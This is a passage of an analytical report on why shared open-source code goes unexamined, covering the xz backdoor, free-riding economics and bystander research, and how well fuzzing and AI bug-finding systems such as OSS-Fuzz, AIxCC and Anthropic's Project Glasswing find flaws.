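Because a trusted person planted the xz backdoor, some researchers want to check people as well as code. Welsh and colleagues propose a continuously updated map of who changes which files, who communicates with whom and in what tone. Software would compare the map at two dates and select the files whose authors had gained influence while their relationships with other developers changed. Only those files would get resource-intensive tests such as fuzzing.

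A false alarm does less harm when reviewers are testing files than when they are accusing people. But fuzzing the files in the xz repository would probably have found nothing. The evidence about Tan is ambiguous. Tan added the backdoor at unusual hours but had sometimes submitted harmless work at similar hours. Welsh and colleagues sorted Tan's GitHub messages by writing style and found that two groups fitted best, which they take as a possible sign of two authors. But one person's style can also change with subject or mood.

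False alarms are a serious problem because attackers are rare. Suppose one of 10,000 new co-maintainers is an attacker, and a monitoring system detects 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 5% of honest people. It would flag about 500 honest volunteers and, most likely, the attacker. Someone would have to investigate all of them, and Przymus and Durieux warn that too much scrutiny drives away valuable contributors. They suggest a less burdensome measure, crediting automated corrections to the tool that made them, so that nobody builds a reputation by running a spelling checker.

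Projects could also verify maintainers' identities. Before Debian accepts a maintainer's signing key, other maintainers must meet that person and check an identity document. Lins and colleagues suggest that other projects could use the European Union's digital identity system when they promote someone to maintainer. They acknowledge that criminals can steal identities and that attackers can bribe real people. Publicly linking developers of privacy tools to their legal names could also expose them to repression.

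### Certifying packages before use

Enyedi proposes a registry in which every package has passed four stages:

1. Automated tools check its dependencies, its build record and whether its build is reproducible.
2. Human auditors review the sensitive parts of the code and look for ways to abuse them.
3. Testers run the package in a restricted environment and watch its behaviour.
4. The registry publishes it with an assurance level and a description of its inputs, outputs and dependencies.

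AI coding tools could be limited to packages from this registry. Microsoft already runs a similar registry of templates for setting up services on its cloud, but its own engineers maintain the templates.

Enyedi argues that the process would have helped with both Log4Shell and xz, but tests neither claim. For Log4Shell, Enyedi says the registry would have refused packages that depended on vulnerable versions, but it could have done that only after someone had reported the flaw. The descriptions of inputs might have helped more. If Log4j's description had specified that it would record any text without acting on it, Ko's patch and the older lookup code would both have needed an explanation. But whoever wrote the description might have listed lookups as a feature.

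For xz, Enyedi relies on several reviewers and on the restricted test run. The test run might well have missed a backdoor designed to stay inactive under investigation.

Enyedi accepts that nobody knows how to extend human certification to thousands of packages. Every new version would need it too. Mathematical proof, which Enyedi suggests for the highest assurance levels, takes even more work. Its best-known success, the seL4 operating-system kernel, has roughly 10,000 lines of C, about as many as Flask has of Python.

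### Investigating afterwards

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j, could follow a failure across organisations after it happened. SecurityInfoWatch's *Trump administration disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* (2025) traces the Board to Executive Order 14028, which also introduced SBOMs into federal purchasing. The Board's task was to analyse major incidents and recommend improvements. Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* notes that its founders modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

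On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Board. Its memo gave the aim as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of attacks on American telephone companies, according to SecureWorld. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) argues that closing such bodies deprives Congress of information it needs for oversight. Senators including Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, asked the department to bring the Board back.

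## Why is shared infrastructure left for someone else to examine?

When the US government closed the Cyber Safety Review Board, it lost one of the few bodies whose job was to look across packages. The companies that depend on those packages could do the work themselves, and many could easily afford it. Economists would explain their reluctance by saying that a review of shared code is a public good, because one user's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's and whoever pays for it can't easily exclude those who don't. A bank that pays for a review of OpenSSL gets the same corrected release as competitors who pay nothing and are therefore free riders.

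How much free riding matters depends on what each user has at stake. Suppose a review costs $50,000 and 1,000 companies use the package. If the review is worth $5,000 to each company, it is worth $5 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone. If it is worth $500,000 to each, each would rather pay than go without, but would still prefer that another company paid. Large users of OpenSSL were probably closer to the second case, which makes their neglect harder to explain.

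### The most careful user and the least careful

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian models several parties who each decide how much effort to put into a shared system. Each party gains v if the system works and pays c per unit of effort. The system's reliability can depend on the sum of their efforts (total effort), the largest effort (best shot) or the smallest (weakest link). Varian compares these cases to a city that relies on the combined strength of one wall, the highest of several walls, or the lowest point of a single wall.

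Varian doesn't specify exactly how reliability depends on effort. Suppose the chance of failure after x units of effort is e^(−x), the same curve as in Anderson's formula for testing. If each unit of effort costs c and a working system is worth v, a party acting alone keeps working until the chance of failure falls to c/v, because further effort would cost more than it gains. Suppose a bank and a shop both use a library, effort costs each of them 1 per unit, and a working system is worth 100 to the bank and 10 to the shop. Acting alone, the bank would aim for 99% reliability and the shop for 90%.

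| How efforts combine | Reliability if each decides alone | Reliability that is best for both together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort or best shot | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Weakest link | 90.0% at most | 98.2% |

In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the bank does all the work and the shop benefits without contributing. This is unfair to the bank, but the result is close to the best possible. In the weakest-link case, the shop stops at 90%, so any further effort by the bank is wasted. The result can be even worse if each expects the other to do nothing, because then neither has a reason to start.

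Finding a single bug is close to the best-shot case. Once Neel Mehta had found and reported Heartbleed, Codenomicon's discovery twelve days later added little. When readers are about equally skilled, finding a bug is more like the total-effort case, since the chance that they all miss it, (1−p)^n, depends on how many of them there are.

Securing every dependency is closer to the weakest-link case, because an attacker needs only one careless or hostile maintainer. An average npm installation in 2018 relied on 39 maintainers. If each maintainer's care were a random number between 0 and 1, the most careful of the 39 would average 0.975 and the least careful 0.025. Varian shows more generally, for parties with different costs, that adding people makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on total effort and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. The many-eyes claim is about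 a package gaining readers, but a program also gains maintainers with every package it adds.

Software can stay secure despite a flaw in one of its dependencies, whereas a chain breaks if any link does. An attacker may be unable to reach a flaw in a package that formats dates, and isolation can contain a bad package. But without isolation, the xz compression library was enough to compromise a login program.

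Varian also shows that the order in which people act can matter. If the bank's stake is only 20 and it announces publicly, before the shop decides, that it will do nothing, the shop does the work and stops at 90%. The bank gets less reliability than the 95% it would have chosen, but it avoids the work and comes out ahead (18 against 16). So a large company can sometimes gain by leaving the reviewing to a less motivated user, which makes the software less reliable for everyone.

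### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) studies a simpler game in which all N players receive a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Each player who acts gives up c, which is smaller than b.

If you act, you get b − c for certain. If you abstain, you get b unless everyone else abstains too. Call the chance that any one player abstains q. The chance that all N − 1 others abstain is then q^(N−1), so abstaining is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. If all players behave alike, the game settles where the two choices are equally good:

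b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table uses a cost of one-tenth of the benefit. The last column shows the chance that nobody acts if everyone stayed as willing as in a group of two, which is the assumption behind (1−p)^n.

| Players | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that nobody acts, if each still acted 90% of the time |
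| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50 | 4.6% | 9.5% | Practically zero |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | Practically zero |

As more players join, each becomes less likely to act, and this slightly outweighs the benefit of having more of them. The chance that nobody acts therefore rises towards c/b, here 10%, but never reaches it. However many players there are, each gets b − c on average, the same as someone who always volunteers.

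One volunteer is often not enough in code review, because a reader can miss the flaw. To include this in the game, suppose finding a flaw is worth ten times the cost of reading the code, and each reader finds it 21% of the time, as Braz's reviewers did with the unchecked number. A company will then read the code as long as the chance that nobody else finds the flaw is above about 48% (0.1 / 0.21).

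| Companies using the package | Chance that each one reads it | Chance that the flaw survives | Chance that it survives if all of them read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100% | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 38% | 44% | 9% |
| 50 | 7% | 47% | Under 0.001% |

When four or fewer companies use a package, all of them read it. Above four, the package becomes slightly less safe as more companies use it. If readers find a flaw only 3% of the time, as Braz's uninstructed reviewers did with the data leak, reading isn't worthwhile even for a company that is the package's only user.

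These results assume that the players are alike and can't coordinate. The game also has N lopsided solutions, in each of which a different player always acts and the others never do, but Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually can't reach these without coordination. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, find that if players revise their choices over time, the one who ends up volunteering need not be the one with the lowest cost. Open-source packages often do settle on a single volunteer, such as Stephen Henson at OpenSSL, whose income was about $20,000 a year, or Lasse Collin at xz, who was unpaid. Once everyone knows someone is doing the work, others have even less reason to offer.

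### Are real people this reluctant?

In laboratory versions of the game, people are less reluctant to volunteer than the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, varied group size. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but groups with no volunteer became rarer as size increased, although the theory predicts the opposite. The researchers explain the difference with a model that adds random variation to the players' choices.

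Some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put people in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one unlucky member $10. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, so that the unlucky member would get the same as the volunteer. Group members had 30 seconds to decide, and could ask to volunteer at the first or the last possible moment.

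Anyone who only wanted the unlucky member to get the money should have waited, in case somebody else paid. But between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost of volunteering and on whether the researchers named the volunteer publicly. Bergstrom and colleagues think people like this explain the success of Linux and Wikipedia.

Even at the low end of 15%, a group of ten independent people would include at least one such volunteer 80% of the time, and a group of fifty almost always would. This is a good reason to doubt the gloomier predictions of the volunteer's dilemma, at least for popular packages and interesting bugs. But Bergstrom and colleagues add that eager volunteers are enough only if the task doesn't need widespread participation. A dependency graph needs somebody careful at every package, including the dull ones, and eager volunteers choose where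 to help.

### Bystanders

Psychologists have a related explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. This can happen without anyone calculating whether acting is worth the effort. In the classic experiment, reported in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students sat in separate rooms and discussed their problems over an intercom. One participant, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Students could not hear what the others were doing about it, and the researchers varied how many others each student believed were listening.

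Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before the victim was cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. The students who did nothing were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right.

The victim, though, needs only one person to help. Darley and Latané calculated the chance of that with the formula used earlier in this report, 1 − (1−p)^n. With the percentages above, the chance that somebody had reported the seizure before the victim was cut off was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. Extra bystanders made almost no difference by that point, but they did delay help. After 45 seconds, the chance that somebody had acted was 50% with one listener and zero with five.

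Later research supports the effect on individuals but casts doubt on the popular lesson that crowds don't help. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people helped modestly less when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew each other.

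Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of intervention by 1.1. Manning, Levine and Collins, in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, examined the New York murder that inspired the original bystander research and found no evidence for the famous story that 38 witnesses watched and did nothing.

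Unexamined code resembles the 1968 experiment more than a street fight, where people can see both the victim and whether anyone is helping. An OpenSSL user in 2013 could see neither the flaw nor whether anyone was looking for it, because the server worked normally and reading code leaves no record. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people help more in dangerous emergencies because they recognise them faster, but a missing length check gives no visible sign of danger. None of these studies involved software review, so they can only suggest what happens there.

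### Naming one person

Programmers at Meta, which owns Facebook, often ask a whole team to review a code change, and the company suspected that each member left the review to the others. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that divided 12,500 programmers there into two groups. When someone in one group requested a review from a team only, the system picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random and assigned that person by name. Changes in this group spent 11.6% less time in review.

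Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so they don't seem to have rushed. Changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down either. This is good evidence that naming a person gets a review done sooner. But Rigby and colleagues did not count the flaws reviewers found. Meta also pays its reviewers and can assign them work, whereas an open-source project has nobody to assign.

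*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows in a theoretical model that assigning more people to the same check can make an organisation less reliable, because each relies on the others. This is a reason for caution about rules that require a second approver, unless each approver is responsible for a particular part of the change.

### Other explanations

Besides free riding, another plausible cause is maintainers' scarce attention, which Nadia Eghbal emphasises in her writing on open source. Copying a package takes none of its maintainer's time, but answering a question or checking a patch does. More users may therefore leave a maintainer with less time to examine the code. On this view, sending a tired maintainer more patches can do harm even when the senders mean well, and the accounts that pressured Collin exploited his limited attention.

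Another of Meta's trials suggests that reviewers with both the time and the knowledge to examine a change are scarce even where they are paid. To spread the work more evenly, the system recommended people who had done little reviewing that week. Calculations on past reviews predicted that the workload of the top-ranked reviewer would fall by 73%, but it fell by 18%. Programmers skipped people who had time but didn't know the code, and they chose the top suggestion for 20% of changes, down from 30%.

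A third explanation is that modern systems are too complex for anyone to understand as a whole, however much they are paid. This explains Log4Shell better than free riding does. Muñoz and Mirosh were professional researchers, their employer had a commercial reason to find such flaws, and they published their result for everyone. The missing step was to connect their result with a logging library, and it isn't clear that anyone knew this was needed.

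The effect of paying reviewers should depend on why shared infrastructure goes unexamined. If the main problem is free riding or overwork, paid reviewers should find many old flaws, as they did in OpenSSL after Heartbleed. If it is complexity, they will clean up individual packages but still miss flaws in how the packages interact.

Free riding also fails to explain why companies neglect combinations that only they use. A company that builds a product from 500 packages gets nearly all the benefit of examining how they fit together, and no outsider is likely to do it instead. Yet after Log4Shell, many companies couldn't say which of their products contained Log4j. The cause seems more likely to be complexity, or a lack of consequences for getting it wrong. Free riding could explain why nobody checked what Debian's version of sshd was loading, because combinations that many people share are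 public goods.

### Paying the people who know the code

In Varian's model, the party with the most to gain can end up doing the work even when someone else could do it more cheaply. Suppose a unit of effort costs a maintainer 1 and a bank 5, because the bank's staff would have to learn the code. A working system is worth 2 to the maintainer and 100 to the bank. If each acts independently, the bank does all the work, spends about 15 and reaches 95% reliability. If the bank instead pays the maintainer to do it, it spends about 4.6 and reaches 99%.

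This is the case for funding maintainers, but it doesn't settle which company should pay. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation dealt with that by asking companies directly. Jim Zemlin spent the night of 23 April 2014 calling firms, and the next day the foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative with thirteen members, each of which pledged $100,000 a year for three years. In Diekmann's game, too, players have a definite answer to what they should do only if they can talk to each other.

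The initiative granted about $1.6 million to eleven projects. OpenSSL received the most, $550,000, and improved greatly afterwards, though nobody can separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity and the new volunteers. Another $250,000 went to Reproducible Builds, whose work now helps Debian refuse packages that nobody can rebuild. That also took more than a decade of work by Debian's volunteers.

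OpenSSH received $50,000, and xz was not among the eleven projects. Ten years after Heartbleed, the attacker reached OpenSSH through xz. This is an example of the weakest-link problem, in which an attacker can target a package that the funder did not choose to improve. The initiative's own census had described xz as vital but ranked it in the lower half of the list.

The Open Source Security Foundation later replaced the initiative, and newer funders include Alpha-Omega, which technology companies pay for, and Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency. The number of projects they support and the amount they spend are weak evidence of whether the funding works. A more useful test would be to fund some packages in a group of similar ones, search the whole group equally hard for flaws a few years later, and compare how many old flaws remain in the funded and unfunded packages. Funders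 could run this test by choosing at random among applicants they consider equally deserving.

Funding also can't help if nobody qualified is free to do the work, as OpenSSL's foundation had found by 2014. A grant can let an existing maintainer leave another job, but training a new maintainer takes years. And money for a single package doesn't pay anyone to examine how it behaves with other packages, unless the grant covers that work.

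### Making somebody liable

Open-source licences usually exclude any warranty, so users bear the cost of most flaws, and companies that build products from the code often pass that cost on to their customers. Varian considers what a court or regulator could do about such situations.

When reliability depends on total effort, Varian would fine whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. The others then need to do nothing. When reliability depends on the weakest link, making one party pay for every failure does not work, because anyone who is fully compensated stops taking care, and one careless party is enough to cause a failure. Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. Each party then has a reason to meet the standard as long as it expects the others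 to do so.

Applying the fine to software would be hard. The maintainer can often fix a flaw with the least work, but a volunteer who faced a large fine would stop publishing. The companies that sell products containing the package can pay the fine, and they can also pay the maintainer.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act broadly follows this reasoning. It makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the digital products they sell in the EU, and requires them to take due care with components that others wrote, including open-source ones. Volunteers who publish code without selling it are largely exempt. Most duties start in December 2027, so there are no results yet.

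The law could reduce free riding, because a manufacturer can't defend itself by saying it expected somebody else to check. It also puts the duty on the party that combined the packages and is best placed to examine the result. But if the standard is modest, a manufacturer could meet it by running a scanner over an SBOM, and a scan in early 2024 would have reported no problem with xz 5.6.1. How much the law improves on that depends on whether regulators and courts ask manufacturers what the packages do together.

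## Can fuzzing and AI bug-finding replace people who understand the code?

Money can't quickly produce more people who understand OpenSSL or systemd, and volunteers tend to skip the dull parts. Automated bug-finding tools get around both problems. A fuzzer can test a library's most boring function all night, and AI models can now read source code and explain what is wrong with it. If these tools remove enough flaws, it may not matter much that hardly anyone understands the code.

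### How a fuzzer works its way into a program

A fuzzer needs a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, give the example of libpng, an image library whose harness loads each input as if it were a PNG picture. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they track which parts of the code each input reaches. They work like this:

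1. Someone supplies a few sample inputs, such as small valid pictures.
2. The fuzzer picks one and changes it at random.
3. It runs the code on the changed input and records the edges that the run crosses. An edge is a step from one block of instructions to another.
4. If the run crossed an edge that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to its samples.
5. If the code crashed, the fuzzer saves the input so that a developer can repeat the crash.

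The fuzzer repeats steps 2 to 5 hundreds or thousands of times a second.

Fuzzing can be much faster when the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code. Suppose a PDF reader rejects any file that doesn't start with the characters %PDF, and compares them one at a time. A fuzzer that tries four random bytes each time would pass this check about once in 4.3 billion tries, which takes seven weeks at a thousand tries a second. A coverage-guided fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at a time gets the first character right about once in 1,024 tries (4 positions × 256 values). The program then moves on to the second comparison, which no earlier input had reached, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. Getting all four characters right takes about 4,100 tries, or four seconds.

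Fuzzers are good at finding memory errors because a tool like AddressSanitizer can detect them without any information about what the code is for. No correct program reads past the end of its memory, whatever its purpose. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 fuzzers on more than 100 planted flaws in C and C++, in which the fuzzers did best on memory corruption and mishandled resources and worse on arithmetic errors.

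Coverage guidance would have helped a fuzzer build a valid Log4j lookup character by character, but Log4j would then have made the network request its developers intended, so the fuzzer would have had nothing to report. Someone could add a rule that flags any request to a server named in the input, but they would first have to decide that a logger shouldn't make such requests. Anyone who had decided that in 2013 would hardly have needed a fuzzer to find the flaw.

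### What OSS-Fuzz finds

OSS-Fuzz is the Google service whose xz settings Jia Tan changed in 2023. By its own count, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025. *Raise or Check?* (2026) reports that the service had 1,320 projects in August 2025 and rebuilds each one daily by default.

Daily fuzzing works well for new mistakes. One study summarised by Shirai and colleagues traced about 77% of some 23,000 bugs to recent changes. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs and found that the median bug took 5 days to detect and another 5.3 days to fix. A later study found that the median bug survived for 324 days. The figures may differ because the later study dated the start of each bug differently. Repairs were still quick in that study, with a median of two days after detection, and the developer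 who introduced a bug also fixed it in about 46% of cases.

Ding and Le Goues also found that a project's bug count can stay low for a long time and then jump, to its developers' surprise. So a long period with few new bugs may mean only that the fuzzer has run out of code it can reach. Shirai and colleagues similarly left out projects with fewer than ten bugs, because finding almost nothing over a long period suggests a faulty setup. This left 563 of 1,311 projects, though some of those excluded had only recently joined.

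### What OSS-Fuzz misses

A security researcher at GitHub looked for flaws in projects that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three of them.

| Project | What OSS-Fuzz was testing | What people found anyway | Why the fuzzers missed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GStreamer, which plays audio and video on Linux desktops | About 19% of the code, with two harnesses | 29 vulnerabilities, after seven years of fuzzing | Nobody had written harnesses for the rest |
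| Poppler, which reads PDF files for Ubuntu's document viewer | About 60% of the code, with 16 harnesses | A malicious document that takes over the computer when someone opens it | The flaw was in DjVuLibre, another library the viewer loads, which the test build left out |
| Exiv2, which handles data attached to photographs | Mostly the code that reads files | More vulnerabilities, after over three years of fuzzing | They were in the code that writes files |

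DjVuLibre reads DjVu, a rival to PDF that few people still use, but the viewer installed it by default on millions of computers. The flaw was inside one package, and a fuzzer aimed at that package might well have found it. The people who set up the tests had apparently not asked which libraries the viewer loads. Asking the same question about sshd would have led someone to xz.

A fuzzer can run every line of code and still miss a bug. In GitHub's example, a function divides by zero only if a number in the request is exactly 4,312, and the fuzzer ran it 1,910 times without a crash. If the number could take 65,536 values and the fuzzer chose among them at random, 1,910 runs would hit the right one less than 3% of the time. Fuzzers can't reach some flaws at all. One in libxml2 needs an input larger than 2 gigabytes, and one in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers typically allow each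 input a few thousandths of a second.

The harnesses contain mistakes as well. FuzzingBrain, a team that builds AI bug-finding systems, audited 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses and proposed 53 corrections. Its paper *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that the projects had merged or verified 45 of them, and that the audit exposed a 25-year-old flaw in OpenSSL which, like Heartbleed, involved reading past the end of allocated memory. Records of past results also contain errors, and *ARVO* (2026) reports that they include more than 300 bugs that may still be unfixed and 2,381 possible false alarms.

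OpenSSL has 139 fuzzing harnesses, far more than most projects, so a shortage of fuzzing does not explain why its flaws were missed. In 2024, Google used a language model to write new harnesses and found another flaw in OpenSSL, this one about twenty years old. Google said the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it, according to The Hacker News (2024).

### How AI systems search code

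A more ambitious use of AI than writing harnesses is to have a language model read the code. In a typical system, the model first maps the project and lists the places where data from outsiders enters. Several copies of the model then examine different parts and suggest possible flaws. For each suggestion, the model writes an input that should trigger the flaw and runs the program on it. A crash confirms the suggestion, and if nothing happens, the model can revise its guess. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that adds the usual fuzzers, sanitizers and a map of which functions call which others.

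Because the model reads the code, it can take the code's purpose into account. It doesn't need a crash to recognise that a program should reject a forged certificate. In wolfSSL, an encryption library, a model made by the AI company Anthropic found a flaw that let an attacker forge certificates, for instance to set up a fake bank website that browsers would accept. Anthropic's search has found roughly 95 flaws that have public entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard list of known vulnerabilities. About a quarter are of this kind, including logins that an attacker can skip and databases that run a stranger's text as a command. The rest are mostly memory errors.

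The claim by Apache's president that no automated tool would have caught Log4Shell may no longer hold, because AI systems now find the same kind of mistake, treating outside text as instructions, in other programs. Nobody can test this cleanly on Log4j itself, because the training data of any current model almost certainly includes descriptions of Log4Shell.

### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). Systems in the semifinal a year earlier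 had found 37%.

These are the combined results of all seven systems. If the systems had been equally good and independent, each would have needed only a 24% chance of finding a given flaw for the group to reach 86%. A similar share of Braz's reviewers, 21%, noticed the unchecked number, but they had only about 140 lines to read. The systems probably found many of the same flaws, so the better ones probably each found more than 24%.

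The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, one of which the maintainers had found and fixed in the meantime. The teams wrote 11 patches for these flaws, all for Java and none for the six in C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. It puts the average cost of a successful task at about $152. Nobody knows how many unplanted flaws the 54 million lines contain, so the 18 can't be turned into a success rate.

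Two of the three winning teams combined language models with fuzzing. The third, Theori, relied mostly on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, and spent the least per repaired flaw. All three used models that are now more than a year old.

### What Anthropic counts

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own software. The company was keeping the model from the public because of its skill at attacking computers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June. Anthropic has also used this and other Claude models to search open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for that search, and these are the figures for 2 November 2026:

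| Stage | Findings | What Anthropic includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that one of six outside security firms tried to reproduce |
| Valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) | Real bugs, including ones already reported and ones the maintainer won't fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Valid findings that have reached the maintainer |
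| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | Findings sent directly, which may contain false alarms |
| Reported in total | 5,087, in 680 projects | The previous two rows added together |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that got a response from the maintainer |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which Anthropic knows of a released fix |

The 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that were real. It doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed, and it may not apply to the candidates that no firm has reviewed, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones to the firms first. It also doesn't cover the 63% of reports that went to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

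Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the totals fell between October and November because the company found that many reported findings were duplicates and stopped counting them. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), posted to a security mailing list, gives an earlier snapshot of 1,596 reports in 281 projects on 22 May. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* gave 97 patches at about that time. The patched share has since risen from 6% to 12%, partly because more time has passed.

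The models are better at spotting real bugs than at rating their severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers checked 1,752 findings Claude had rated high or critical, and judged 1,587 of them real but only 1,094 high or critical. Maintainers seem to rate severity lower still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but this comparison uses Anthropic's own records.

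### Schneier's doubts

The security writer Bruce Schneier accepts that Anthropic's search is finding real flaws, but he wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data" (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He found it weird that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and said Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also said it was simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

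Anthropic had already explained the low number of patches by saying that it was still within the 90 days it normally gives maintainers before publishing, that it had probably missed unannounced fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has weakened since May. The November figures are consistent with overload, but maintainers may also consider many of the findings unimportant, and the gap in severity ratings gives some support to that. Publishing the maintainers' decision on every report would help distinguish between these explanations.

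Anthropic partly addresses the secrecy problem by publishing a fingerprint of each finding's details. Once the details are public, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that the company hasn't altered them, but it doesn't show whether the finding is correct. Garrity also could not reconcile Anthropic's published records. When he checked, the headline figure was 421 patched findings, but the detailed ledger showed 202.

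Schneier's claim about other models is hard to accept without qualification. Anthropic cites outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. But these tests measure skill at attacking and don't directly compare how many flaws different models find in the same code. Schneier's complaint about missing data also applies to his own claim.

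### The people at the receiving end

Open-source maintainers were already getting large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports before Project Glasswing began. Anthropic reports that several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity and that some asked it to slow down. Anthropic's own bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in its systems, requires a working demonstration and lets the company close false or theoretical AI-written reports.

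Someone still has to spend time checking a false report. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the curl project, received five findings from Mythos. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to contradict the 94.2% figure, but sorting them required someone who knew what behavior curl guarantees its users.

The average project in Anthropic's count has received about 7.5 reports. Anthropic says a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. Fixing 7.5 such bugs one after another would take about 15 weeks, longer than the 90-day window. This estimate is pessimistic because many of the bugs are less serious and maintainers can fix several at once, but it also leaves out the other demands on their time.

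Companies that repair their own code fix flaws much faster than open-source projects do. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-scanning tool to business customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This fits the earlier evidence on attention and funding. When finding flaws takes very little effort, the main shortage is of people who can judge and repair them.

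Google is also trying to automate the repairs. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, report that OSS-Fuzz now passes certain crashes to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. The agent tests several explanations of the cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the program compiles, the crash is gone and the existing tests still pass. Google engineers also read every patch, a step they call temporary, and the service sends nothing to projects that refuse AI-written code. So far it handles only memory errors in C and C++.

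### Looking for code that someone has hidden

Ordinary fuzzing is poor at finding deliberately planted backdoors because a program doesn't crash when it lets an attacker in. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called Lily that looks for backdoors by recording a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program.

Lily runs the new version of a program on inputs saved from earlier fuzzing to record which combinations of system calls are normal. It then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input produces a combination not on record, Lily tries the same input on the old version. If the old version behaves differently, Lily raises an alarm and points to the changed lines. In 2011, for example, attackers altered vsFTPd, a file-transfer program, so that anyone who gave ":)" as a username got full control of the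 server. A normal login never starts a command shell, so the ":)" login would stand out.

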